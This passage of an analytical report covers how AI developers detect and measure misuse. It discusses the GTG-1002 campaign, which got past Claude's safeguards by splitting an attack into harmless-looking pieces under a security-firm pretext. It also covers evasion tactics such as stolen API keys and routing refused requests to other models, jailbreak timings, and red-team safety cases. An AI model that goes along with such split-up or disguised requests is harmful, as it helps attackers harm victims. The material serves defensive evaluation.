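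Grouping accounts helps investigators find the ones the classifier misses. Suppose the 100 malicious accounts belong to ten operations with ten accounts each, and the classifier catches 20 percent of the accounts. If it catches or misses each account independently, it has an 89 percent chance of flagging at least one account in any given operation, which investigators can then use to look for the rest. In practice the chance is lower, because people in the same operation tend to use the same disguise.

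When a company isn't sure that a flagged account is malicious, it can also take a milder step than a ban, such as asking for proof of identity, blocking a single answer or watching the account for longer. Watching disrupts innocent users less but gives a real attacker more time. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because its activity went on for so long, which suggests that a shorter campaign might have escaped detection.

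### What earlier tests had foreseen

Anthropic had some warning that a campaign like this was possible. Its evaluations had shown the cyber capabilities of AI models doubling in six months. Its monitoring had also found a criminal using Claude Code for large-scale extortion, which the company described that August in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). People directed that work more closely than in the espionage campaign. Anthropic had expected these capabilities to keep improving but was struck by how quickly attackers used them at scale.

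The tests had therefore identified the capability, but they did not predict who would use it, when, or how the attackers would get past the safeguards. Anthropic's publications on GTG-1002 mention no earlier exercise in which red teamers posed as a security firm and split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. A test that checks one request at a time would have had trouble detecting this method, because many of the individual requests were reasonable.

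Goldstein and Sastry note that observed misuse can prompt new red teaming, and one such exercise could be based on GTG-1002. Red teamers could attack a practice network with the model's help, giving it the work in pieces, across several accounts and under a pretext. They would record how often the model refused, whether the monitoring staff connected the accounts, and how far the attack got before they did. European banks already use planted attacks to measure detection.

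The exercise should also include real security firms doing legitimate work, to show how many the safeguards would block. The red team should vary its cover story. Otherwise the company may end up with a classifier that recognises the one GTG-1002 used but misses the same attack from someone who claims to be a university lecturer.

Anthropic's 2026 report shows why such a test is necessary. An Iranian user developing malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also split its work across sessions, and Claude answered some of its requests. A red team that tried only direct requests might have reported a 90 percent refusal rate and missed the weakness that attackers had used in 2025 and were still using.

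Anthropic has already developed some tests in areas where it has observed misuse. Alongside its cases on conventional weapons, it published new evaluations of whether models can locate people from fragments of information and whether they can engineer simulated drones to hit a moving target. Newer models did steadily better on these evaluations.

### Which predicted misuse has appeared

In November 2025 Anthropic predicted that other attackers would adopt GTG-1002's techniques. Ten months later it reported that they had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals. One French-speaking political activist used Claude against 42 organisations, including parties and media outlets, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The prediction is an example of early warning that gave defenders some months to prepare, although Anthropic itself judged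 that it had come true.

Claude has also been used for large-scale fraud. A Chinese company used it to operate more than 4,700 fake profiles on dating apps presented as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these profiles talked with at least 25,000 real users. The company hired people to make live video calls, which Claude could not do. OpenAI has reported similar cases. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams, fake legal services, influence campaigns and state-linked harassment among the cases in OpenAI's February report.

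Government surveillance has turned out to involve a lot of routine office work. Chinese officials used Claude to write daily reports on dissidents, and one bureau produced a manual on how to do this. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. People in such cases mostly asked for help with code, translations and reports, so a tester who asked the model for a plan to oppress a population would learn little about this kind of misuse.

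People have used models to produce large amounts of political propaganda, as many had feared, but most of it has reached few readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic found little sign of a real audience for most of them. The propaganda that reached the most people went out through state broadcasters that already had listeners. Anthropic sometimes intervened before an operation could build an audience, and those cases don't show how many people the operation would have reached otherwise.

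The five cases of biological misuse in the 2026 report involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The report contains no case of a chatbot helping an amateur make a biological weapon, which is the best-known prediction about AI and biology. One of the scientists was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given him clerical help with data and study design, because the company's classifiers had confined the work to weaker models. Anthropic did not take the five cases as a sign that Claude was creating an imminent biological threat.

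This fits the laboratory trial in which chatbots gave novices little measurable help, but it is weak evidence that the danger is small. Classifiers may have deterred some people, others may have used a different model, and very rare misuse could be absent from any one year's reports. Anthropic also searched 30 days of use linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few could have served either medicine or weapons, and intent was the hardest thing to establish.

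Anthropic has also not described a major intrusion in which an AI system chose its own victims. Some operations collected data on a schedule without supervision, but people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. In the period covered by the 2026 report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. It was illicit distillation, which means secretly using a model's answers to train a competing one. The lack of other cases could mean that the stronger safeguards and restricted access worked, or that misuse went unnoticed.

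According to Anthropic, Google also published a threat tracker on distillation earlier in 2026. Distillation matters for misuse because the copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic found that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

None of these reports shows how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and wrote that they were not typical. The counts of five biology cases and nine influence operations therefore can't be used to compare how common the two are. To estimate a trend, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the company checked, how it chose them and how its detection methods had changed since the previous report.

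### What monitoring cannot see

A developer can miss a lot when people run models on their own computers, as the Malian surveillance system shows. The consultant used Claude to write the software, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped his work with Claude, but the system remained in use. The group in Yemen had also built a simulation program that could run without Claude.

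Even when people use commercial models, each company may see only part of the work. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that malicious users may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. The dating company used Claude for conversations, a second model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to create pictures. The platform behind the chikungunya request automatically sent questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic might think a refusal had ended the attempt when the user had got the answer elsewhere.

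Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they know, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Kenya. But each has to notice something suspicious before it knows what to share, and sharing customers' data more widely would create privacy problems. Cooperation also does nothing about models on private computers.

People who take care to look ordinary are the hardest to find. A Russian buyer used Claude to request quotes and prepare tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, and each request resembled normal office work. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so for a month his requests appeared among those of the keys' real owners. The chikungunya platform routed its traffic through a service that kept no record of the content, so investigators had less to read.

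Anthropic notes that users who talk openly about causing harm are often unsophisticated. The people a company catches are therefore likely to be more careless than those it misses, so tests based only on known cases would prepare it mainly for careless attackers. Red teamers can correct for this by disguising a known case better, for example by using several providers, slowing the requests down or hiding them in a legitimate customer's traffic. If the monitoring staff miss the exercise, the company learns that a fall in detected misuse may mean only that attackers have become better at hiding.

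## A safety case that turns red-team effort into a running risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to estimate the risk of misuse without having to catch anyone misusing the model. Red teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then calculates how many malicious people would make that effort and how much harm they would do. The developer repeats the measurement for as long as the model is in use, so a sudden drop in the effort required gives early warning of misuse.

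A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The British nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, and the car and healthcare industries later adopted them.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer argue this with confidence for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so they had to rely on safeguards. The hypothetical developer in the proposal is in the same position and has to support three claims. The first is that the model adds to the risk only by helping novices along a route to harm that the developer has identified. The second is that testing and timely repairs keep the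 expected harm from that route below a set threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Three of the six people who wrote the proposal worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had already argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that assessing risk from test results requires a detailed account of how the harm would come about. For example, a developer that learns a red team broke its safeguards in seven hours still doesn't know whether that is long enough to deter the people it is worried about.

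### From hours of red teaming to expected harm

The developer first asks specialists in the threat to write a set of requests that a misuser would need answered. Red teamers try to get answers from the model with its safeguards on, in any order and with any wording they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they got answered within a given number of hours.

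The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. Another red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. Experts adjust the penalty for illegal methods that criminals could use but testers can't. The developer then combines the curves into one estimate of how long it takes to get any given number of requests answered.

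That estimate goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It covers novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. In other words, the developer takes each possible amount of effort, multiplies the share of novices who would make it by their chance of success, and adds up the results. Multiplying the total by the number of attempts and the damage gives the expected harm.

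The developer makes this calculation once for a world without the model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the harm that the model adds. The safeguards reduce it by making novices take longer to reach the same chance of success. If a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days in total to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*),

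where *p*₀ is the chance of success with an unprotected model and *p*₁ is the chance with a protected one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes three useful requests a day and that 60 answers give a 10 percent chance of success. With an unprotected model, getting those answers takes 20 days. If getting the requests past the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same 10 percent chance, and anyone who gives up after 40 days has a lower chance of success.

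Red teaming supplies only *E*(*r*). The number of attempts, the damage and the time people would spend come from surveys of specialists. The chance of success with an unprotected model comes from capability tests, which could include uplift trials like OpenAI's 2024 biology trial.

The risk model also depends on six assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues admit are false. For example, they assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although news that an AI model is easy to misuse could attract more people. They also assume that novices would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the AI model affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The developer is supposed to compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk, but overstating it too much would cause false alarms and burden the developer with unnecessary precautions.

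### What it is worth to find a weakness early

A simpler version of the calculation, also with invented numbers, shows why the developer should keep testing after release. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model whose safeguards take 50 hours to defeat. If 2 percent of them (20 people) are willing to spend that long, and 5 percent of those 20 then cause harm they otherwise could not, the expected result is one case of harm a year.

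Now suppose someone discovers a weakness that cuts the time needed from 50 hours to 5. With only 5 hours needed, 20 percent of the 1,000 people persist. If 5 percent of those 200 succeed, the rate rises to ten cases a year, nine more than before. If the developer closes the weakness after a week, it adds 9/52, or about 0.17, expected cases. If it stays open for a month it adds 0.75, and for six months, 4.5. Closing it after a week instead of six months therefore prevents about 4.3 expected cases.

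The delay is counted from when misusers can first exploit the weakness, which may be long before the developer learns of it. If the red team takes five months to find the weakness and the developer then repairs it in a week, it will have added about 3.9 cases by then. In this example, a faster search would prevent far more cases than a faster repair.

The benefit also depends on who the extra people are. The 180 who join in only when misuse becomes easier are less determined than the original 20 and may be worse at the rest of the job. If 1 percent of them succeed, the rate rises to 2.8 cases a year instead of ten, and early discovery prevents only a fifth as much harm.

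This example assumes the harm starts at once, whereas the proposal allows for the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices started their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. A universal jailbreak is a method that anyone can easily apply to almost any harmful request to get the answer an unprotected model would give. The simulated risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because people needed time to use their new access.

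The hypothetical developer follows three policies based on this reasoning. It releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects any dangerous deployment within a month of recognising the problem. If it can't repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access to the model. With three months before the risk gets too high and one month for repairs, the developer has at most two months to notice the jailbreak.

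Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings. They concede that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leave fast threats as an open question. The method is therefore better suited to long projects, such as making a biological weapon, than to hacking, where exploiting a weakness can take only hours, as in Anthropic's espionage case.

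### How long government testers need

AISI has published some of the few measurements of this kind of effort. Its experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, often in cooperation with the developer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Defeating the later system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

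This was a large improvement, but AISI compared only two systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as a change "between model generations", although AISI did not identify the systems or say that one succeeded the other. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It expected a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop one, and cautioned that a jailbroken model's answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

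Other measurements varied just as much between subjects and companies. Xander Davies of AISI, who also worked on the safety case, presented some of them in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes, and others about five hours. Davies called the time needed "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

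He attributed the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard ability test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to misuse, and has to measure the effort again for its next model.

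No post listed on AISI's blog by October 2026 announces a newer timing for biological misuse. The published timings show how long an expert takes to find one attack that works, but the safety case's uplift model needs the time novices would take to get a whole series of requests answered. If a novice needed ten times as long as AISI's expert to find a universal jailbreak, the search would take 70 hours. That would add less than two working weeks to an attempt that by definition already lasts more than two. Someone prepared to work on a weapon for months might accept that delay. The search would deter such a person much more if bans kept interrupting it or if the developer fixed the weakness soon after the person found it.

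### Bounties and repairs

A test before release estimates the risk only at that time. After release, many more people can look for weaknesses, and some will publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want paid red teamers to keep searching for months, with access to the same websites, social media and black markets as misusers. The developer would also offer a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a way past the safeguards. If jailbreaks sell on black markets for less than a novice could conceivably spend, the developer would buy them.

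A bounty brings in people with a wider range of skills than a company could hire. It also pays only for success, so participants have no financial reason to go easy on the model. Contracted red teamers might go easy on it, particularly if they own shares in the developer or get bored. Under the proposal, these contractors get a flat wage and a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, they own no equity, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.

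Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Applicants needed experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026. The bounty covered only Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop programming tool, and excluded ChatGPT's website and the interface that other companies' software uses to access the model.

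A three-month bounty on one product can uncover weaknesses, but it can't keep the estimate current for all the ways people use a model. An unclaimed reward could mean that the safeguards were too difficult to defeat for $25,000, or that few capable people tried. To tell these apart, the developer would need to know how many hours participants spent searching, which paid red teamers can record more easily than volunteers.

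When someone reports a jailbreak, the hypothetical developer adds it to the training data for the model and its classifiers, which are updated every 24 hours. A novice who can use only a few answers a day might then get little out of a jailbreak before it stops working. To measure how much these updates help, the developer can make variations of a jailbreak, give them to different red teamers, and count how many more requests each gets answered before the updates take effect. This also shows whether an update stops related attacks or only the exact wording reported.

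Some weaknesses need more than a quick update. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company patched several weaknesses found by American and British government testers. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching the single attack. Such a redesign could take longer than the daily updates in the proposal, and the developer might have to restrict access in the meantime. These discoveries are fairly common. AISI reported that its biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

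A repair can also fail when the company releases a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checks that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and new rounds of automated red teaming. The new rounds are needed to find other weaknesses, because retesting old jailbreaks only shows whether known ones have returned.

Anthropic uses some of the same elements in a risk report from early 2026. It lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It separately assesses the threat from publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks, with evidence on how available they are and how the company deals with them.

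### Unknown misusers and unrepresentative testers

Nobody knows how many people would like to misuse a model, so a developer could be far above or far below its threshold without knowing it. In the worked example, assuming 100 would-be misusers instead of 1,000 lowers the original rate to one case in ten years, and assuming 10,000 raises it to ten cases a year. The new weakness increases the rate tenfold whichever number is used, so the method is better at showing that risk has risen than at showing that it is acceptable.

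Even the tenfold increase depends on guesses about how many people would persist for 5 hours or for 50. The chance of success is also uncertain. For example, the results of the laboratory trial with novices were consistent both with chatbots making no difference and with chatbots more than doubling the success rate. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than having no model. That is reasonable if the developer publishes a range of results and the guesses behind them. A single figure just below the threshold would deserve little trust, especially since the company that wants to release the model also chooses the inputs.

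Differences between red teamers and real misusers can make the estimate too high or too low. The proposal calls for red teamers who are better than novices at defeating safeguards, which makes the risk look higher than it is. They may also choose the easiest requests first, while a real misuser needs answers to particular questions. But criminals can do things that testers can't, such as use stolen accounts, as the French-speaking activist did in Anthropic's 2026 report. The estimate also leaves out skilled groups and states. If the model could help them substantially, the claim that it endangers the public only through novices would be false, even if the safeguards did well in the test.

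A misuser can also take a refused question to another company's model, as the platform behind the chikungunya request did automatically. The misuser then needs only enough effort to get past the least protected suitable model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to jailbreak.

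A calculation that counts only the harm each model adds can understate the total risk. If a poorly protected competitor already offers the same help, a developer's own model adds little, and the developer can truthfully report a low figure. Two companies with equally weak safeguards could each report a low figure because the other's model is available. A government that wants to know the total risk would have to estimate it for all available models together.

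### Shared jailbreaks and automated attackers

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to the time others need to use it, because once someone posts a universal jailbreak, other people only have to copy it. In AISI's comparison, the 10-minute jailbreak of the earlier system used an attack that was already public. The seven hours for the later system would also stop being a useful estimate if someone published the new attack and the developer did not fix the weakness.

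The public can also spend many more hours searching than a red team can. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert needs 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and that hobbyists are a tenth as efficient. If 1,000 hobbyists each spend an hour a week looking, together they will find about one a week. Red teamers who watch public forums can learn of a posted jailbreak as soon as misusers do, but they may never see one that circulates in a private group.

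Automation also weakens the measure, because a program can search without taking up the attacker's time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If novices could use such programs, the developer would need to know how much money they would spend as well as how much time. FAR.AI measures cost, which suits this situation better. Its lower bound of $14,000 for the strongest models is less than half the $30,000 limit in Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice. At that price, some people the safety case covers could afford a jailbreak if they had the skill to run the search.

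Another way to measure effort is to count attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because, if each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting unsafe help, the model would fail a 100-attempt budget 63 percent of the time.

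Automation also makes improvements in refusal rates matter less. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average for one success with Astra and between two and three with the older model. The difference would matter to someone typing each attempt by hand, but hardly at all to someone using a program. In practice, thousands of attempts would also give classifiers more chances to flag the account. An estimate of the effort an automated attack takes therefore has to include the classifiers and bans that a real attacker would face. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the system card measure the model without these safeguards.

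A developer's risk estimate can also be wrong because the safeguards it tested were not running for all users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A red team testing the public version during that period could have measured its protection correctly and learned nothing about the contractors' version. To support the claim that safeguards stay in place, the developer would have to check regularly that they are on for every group of users.

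## How European banks test their defences against current threats

Large European banks regularly hire people to break into their computer systems without telling their own security staff. The attackers copy the methods of criminals and hostile states likely to target that bank. Regulators call this threat-led penetration testing. It shows how much of an attack the defenders notice. AI companies can't learn what share of misuse they detect just by counting the cases they have caught.

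A threat-led test follows an entire attack through a bank's staff, procedures and technology, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time. The Bank of England and two other British regulators run a programme of threat-led tests called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic*, the programme is meant to give firms a prioritised list of weaknesses to repair.

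The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains the EU's method, Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU). Authorities adopt the framework voluntarily, but Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, available on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, make the tests compulsory for many institutions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and closely follows TIBER-EU.

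The duty applies to banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified. It also covers some insurers, stock exchanges and payment companies. They must run a test at least every three years, unless the authority asks for more or fewer tests. The ECB is the responsible authority for "significant" banks, a legal category that covers the largest ones. It has adopted TIBER-EU for them, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reported.

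### One test from start to finish

A test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank chooses someone to lead the test and has three months to send the authority a project plan and a code name. A small control team then runs the test. Within the bank, only this team and the management body should know about it.

Within six months of the notification, the bank must also define the scope. It lists its critical functions, such as payments, and explains which ones the test will cover. For each system, it then sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter a transfer in a payment system. The management body and the authority must both approve the scope.

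An outside company then investigates who would attack the bank and how. The Commission expects this to take about four weeks. The company looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, stolen information for sale, and anything employees have posted online that would help an intruder. It also profiles the likely attackers, including their motives and usual methods.

The company uses this research to propose attack scenarios, and the leader of the control team selects at least three. The threat report must include an attack that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. At most one selected scenario may depart from known threats, for example by using a method that experts expect but nobody has used yet. The ECB also wants testers to combine the techniques of several real attackers instead of replaying an old attack.

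After two or three weeks of planning, the testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The Commission insists on secrecy because staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. The testers report to the control team and the authority every week.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the defences further in. The ECB reasons that a real attacker may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. A leg-up should not involve switching off security controls or handing over a flag, and the testers have to record it in their report.

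An attack on live systems could interrupt payments or expose customer data, so the control team can stop the test at any time. The testers may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. If the defenders detect the intrusion and are about to call the police, the control team must intervene, without revealing the test if possible. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can complete the test together.

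The defenders learn of the test when the attack is over. Within four weeks, the testers report which flags they reached and which methods worked. The defenders use that report to list the actions they detected at each step, with log entries as evidence. The two sides also replay the attack together and try variations, including some that the testers could not complete. Both tasks must be finished within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

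Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. This makes the findings harder to ignore. The control team can also begin repairing a critical weakness before the attack ends.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and TIBER-EU has no pass or fail. If the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks and the bank uses all the time allowed before and after it, the process takes 14 to 15 months, plus the time the authority needs to check the documents.

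### Who may play the attacker

Some financial companies may use their own employees as testers. The authority must approve this and check that the company has enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the company or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months.

A company that uses in-house testers must still hire outside testers for every third test, and a team that mixes the two counts as in-house. If the company runs a test every three years, nine years can pass between tests by outsiders. Significant banks must use outside testers every time.

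The ECB prefers outside testers because they bring a fresh view and may have more up-to-date skills. In-house testers already know what the bank can detect, so their attack is less like a stranger's. The ECB also warns that in-house testers may be less transparent.

Even when the testers are in-house, the threat intelligence must come from an outside company. This is arguably the more important rule, because the choice of attackers largely determines how hard the test is. A bank that wrote its own threat report could choose attackers it was already prepared for.

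The bank selects and pays the outside testers, which gives them a conflict of interest. The authority limits the bank's influence by vetting the testers before they sign a contract and by approving the attack plan. Under TIBER-EU, it can also refuse the attestation if the bank does not run the test in good faith. Contracted testers of AI models have the same conflict of interest, but a developer that hires its own red team may not need anyone's approval for the team or its plan.

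### What the tests find and what they cost

British regulators used to share CBEST results only with the firms that took part, but now publish the common findings, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* examines how well firms kept attackers out, how well they detected and responded to those who got in, and how mature their threat intelligence was. The *2025 CBEST thematic* combines results from banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial market infrastructure. The regulators released it on 21 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

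American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that their test findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". It points in particular to poor management of security updates and weak controls on who can access systems.

This result is useful because a bank that prepared only for sophisticated attacks might neglect these faults. But it doesn't show whether the tests make banks safer. The same faults may recur because banks fail to repair them, or because the regulators test different firms each year. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same firms from one test to the next, which they can't do with a report that combines many firms' results.

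The tests are also expensive, and the ECB gives their cost as a reason for the three-year interval. It does not state a price, but the staffing rules allow a rough estimate of the labour. An outside red team needs at least three people and a threat-intelligence team at least two. If they work full-time, the red team's 12 weeks of attack and the intelligence team's four weeks of research add up to 44 person-weeks. This excludes planning, reports, repairs and all work by the bank's own staff.

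### Planting misuse in live traffic

AI companies could use the same kind of secret test to measure their misuse monitoring. Red teamers would open ordinary accounts and try to misuse the model, while the staff who investigate suspicious accounts would not know which ones were planted. The company would know how many planted accounts the staff should find.

Suppose red teamers plant 50 cases over three months and the monitoring staff catch 20, or 40 percent. The staff also catch 30 real cases in the same period. If they catch real cases at the same rate, there were about 30/0.4 = 75 real cases, of which they missed 45. In general, the estimate is

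*N* = *Rn*/*k*,

where *R* is the number of real cases caught, *n* is the number planted, and *k* is the number of planted cases caught.

With only 50 planted cases, the detection rate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 27.6 to 53.8 percent, which implies between 56 and 109 real cases. Chance also affects how many real cases the staff catch, and allowing for this widens the range to roughly 50 to 115. With 200 planted cases, of which the staff caught 80, the first range would narrow to between 64 and 90.

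A larger sample does not help if real misusers behave differently from the testers. If the staff catch only 20 percent of real cases, 30 catches imply 150 cases instead of 75. The test could easily lead to this kind of underestimate, because a red team that copies known cases copies people who got caught.

The company can reduce this problem by planting cases of varying difficulty. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted cases are crude and 25 are carefully disguised, and the staff catch 18 of the crude ones (72 percent) and two of the disguised ones (8 percent). If 28 of the 30 real cases they caught were crude and two were disguised, the estimated total is 28/0.72 + 2/0.08, or about 64. If 24 were crude and six were disguised, it is about 108. The estimate for disguised cases depends on just two planted cases that the staff caught, so the company should mostly plant cases that are hard to find.

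Repeating the exercise can also help explain why the number of real cases caught has changed. Suppose the staff catch 30 real cases in one quarter and 15 in the next. If they still catch 40 percent of equally difficult planted cases, real misuse has probably halved. If they now catch only 20 percent, the estimated number of real cases is still 75 and the monitoring has got worse.

The red team knows when each planted case began, so it can also measure how quickly the staff react. In the safety case described by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has at most two months to notice a universal jailbreak. If the staff typically take three months to find a planted account that uses one, monitoring alone will be too slow.

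AI companies could also use leg-ups. If a model refuses everything the red teamers ask, they may never get far enough to test the monitoring, so the company could give some of them a working jailbreak or access to a version of the model with fewer refusals. It would have to analyse these cases separately, because they show what happens after the first protection fails but not how often it fails.

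An outside company should help choose the cases, as in the bank tests. Police, banks and other AI companies may know of operations that the developer's monitoring missed.

### Where an AI company differs from a bank

A bank defends its own assets, so it knows roughly what an attacker wants and can set flags accordingly. An AI company mostly looks for harm to other people, which may happen after the user has left the chat. For example, a fraudster can have a chatbot write a letter and then send it from an ordinary email account, where the company cannot see it.

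A bank's defenders look for intruders, whereas people who misuse an AI model are customers among millions of others, and most of what they do may be permitted. Flagging more accounts also produces more false alarms, so the AI company needs to report how many innocent users it flagged as well as the share of planted cases it caught.

AI companies also have less financial reason than banks to pay for a test that could show their monitoring is poor. A bank that fails to stop a theft may lose its own money, while the victims of AI misuse are usually outside the AI company. EU law requires banks to run the tests even though they have more to lose from an attack.

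Realistic planted misuse can also harm outsiders. A bank can consent to an attack on its own systems, but the targets of an AI company's fake fraud would not have agreed to take part. The red team would have to use invented victims and practice networks, which might make its cases easier to recognise as tests. In biology, a successful test could give the testers dangerous information, so the company would have to restrict who took part and how they stored the answers.

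The company would also need its own version of a control team. Someone who knows about the exercise would have to stop investigators from reporting a planted case to the police or other AI companies, without slowing the response to a real case.

The three-year interval between banks' tests would be far too long for AI companies, which release new models and change their safeguards within months. Planting a few test cases every week would suit them better than one large exercise, and would warn them sooner if an update had damaged the monitoring.

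It is unclear whether any AI developer has tested its misuse monitoring in this way. AISI's published timings show how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, but not whether the developer's investigators would have noticed the attempts. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 came somewhat closer, because a winning prompt had to avoid triggering moderation. But because the bounty rewarded the first success, it can't show what share of malicious accounts OpenAI would catch.

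## The Gujarat audit experiment and the rules for AI assessors

European banks choose and pay the outside testers who attack their systems, and AI companies often do the same. How much this biases results in AI is hard to measure because nobody knows the true level of risk, but pollution is easier to measure. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared auditors' reports on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with second measurements from the same factories. They also changed who appointed and paid some of the auditors, and measured the effect.

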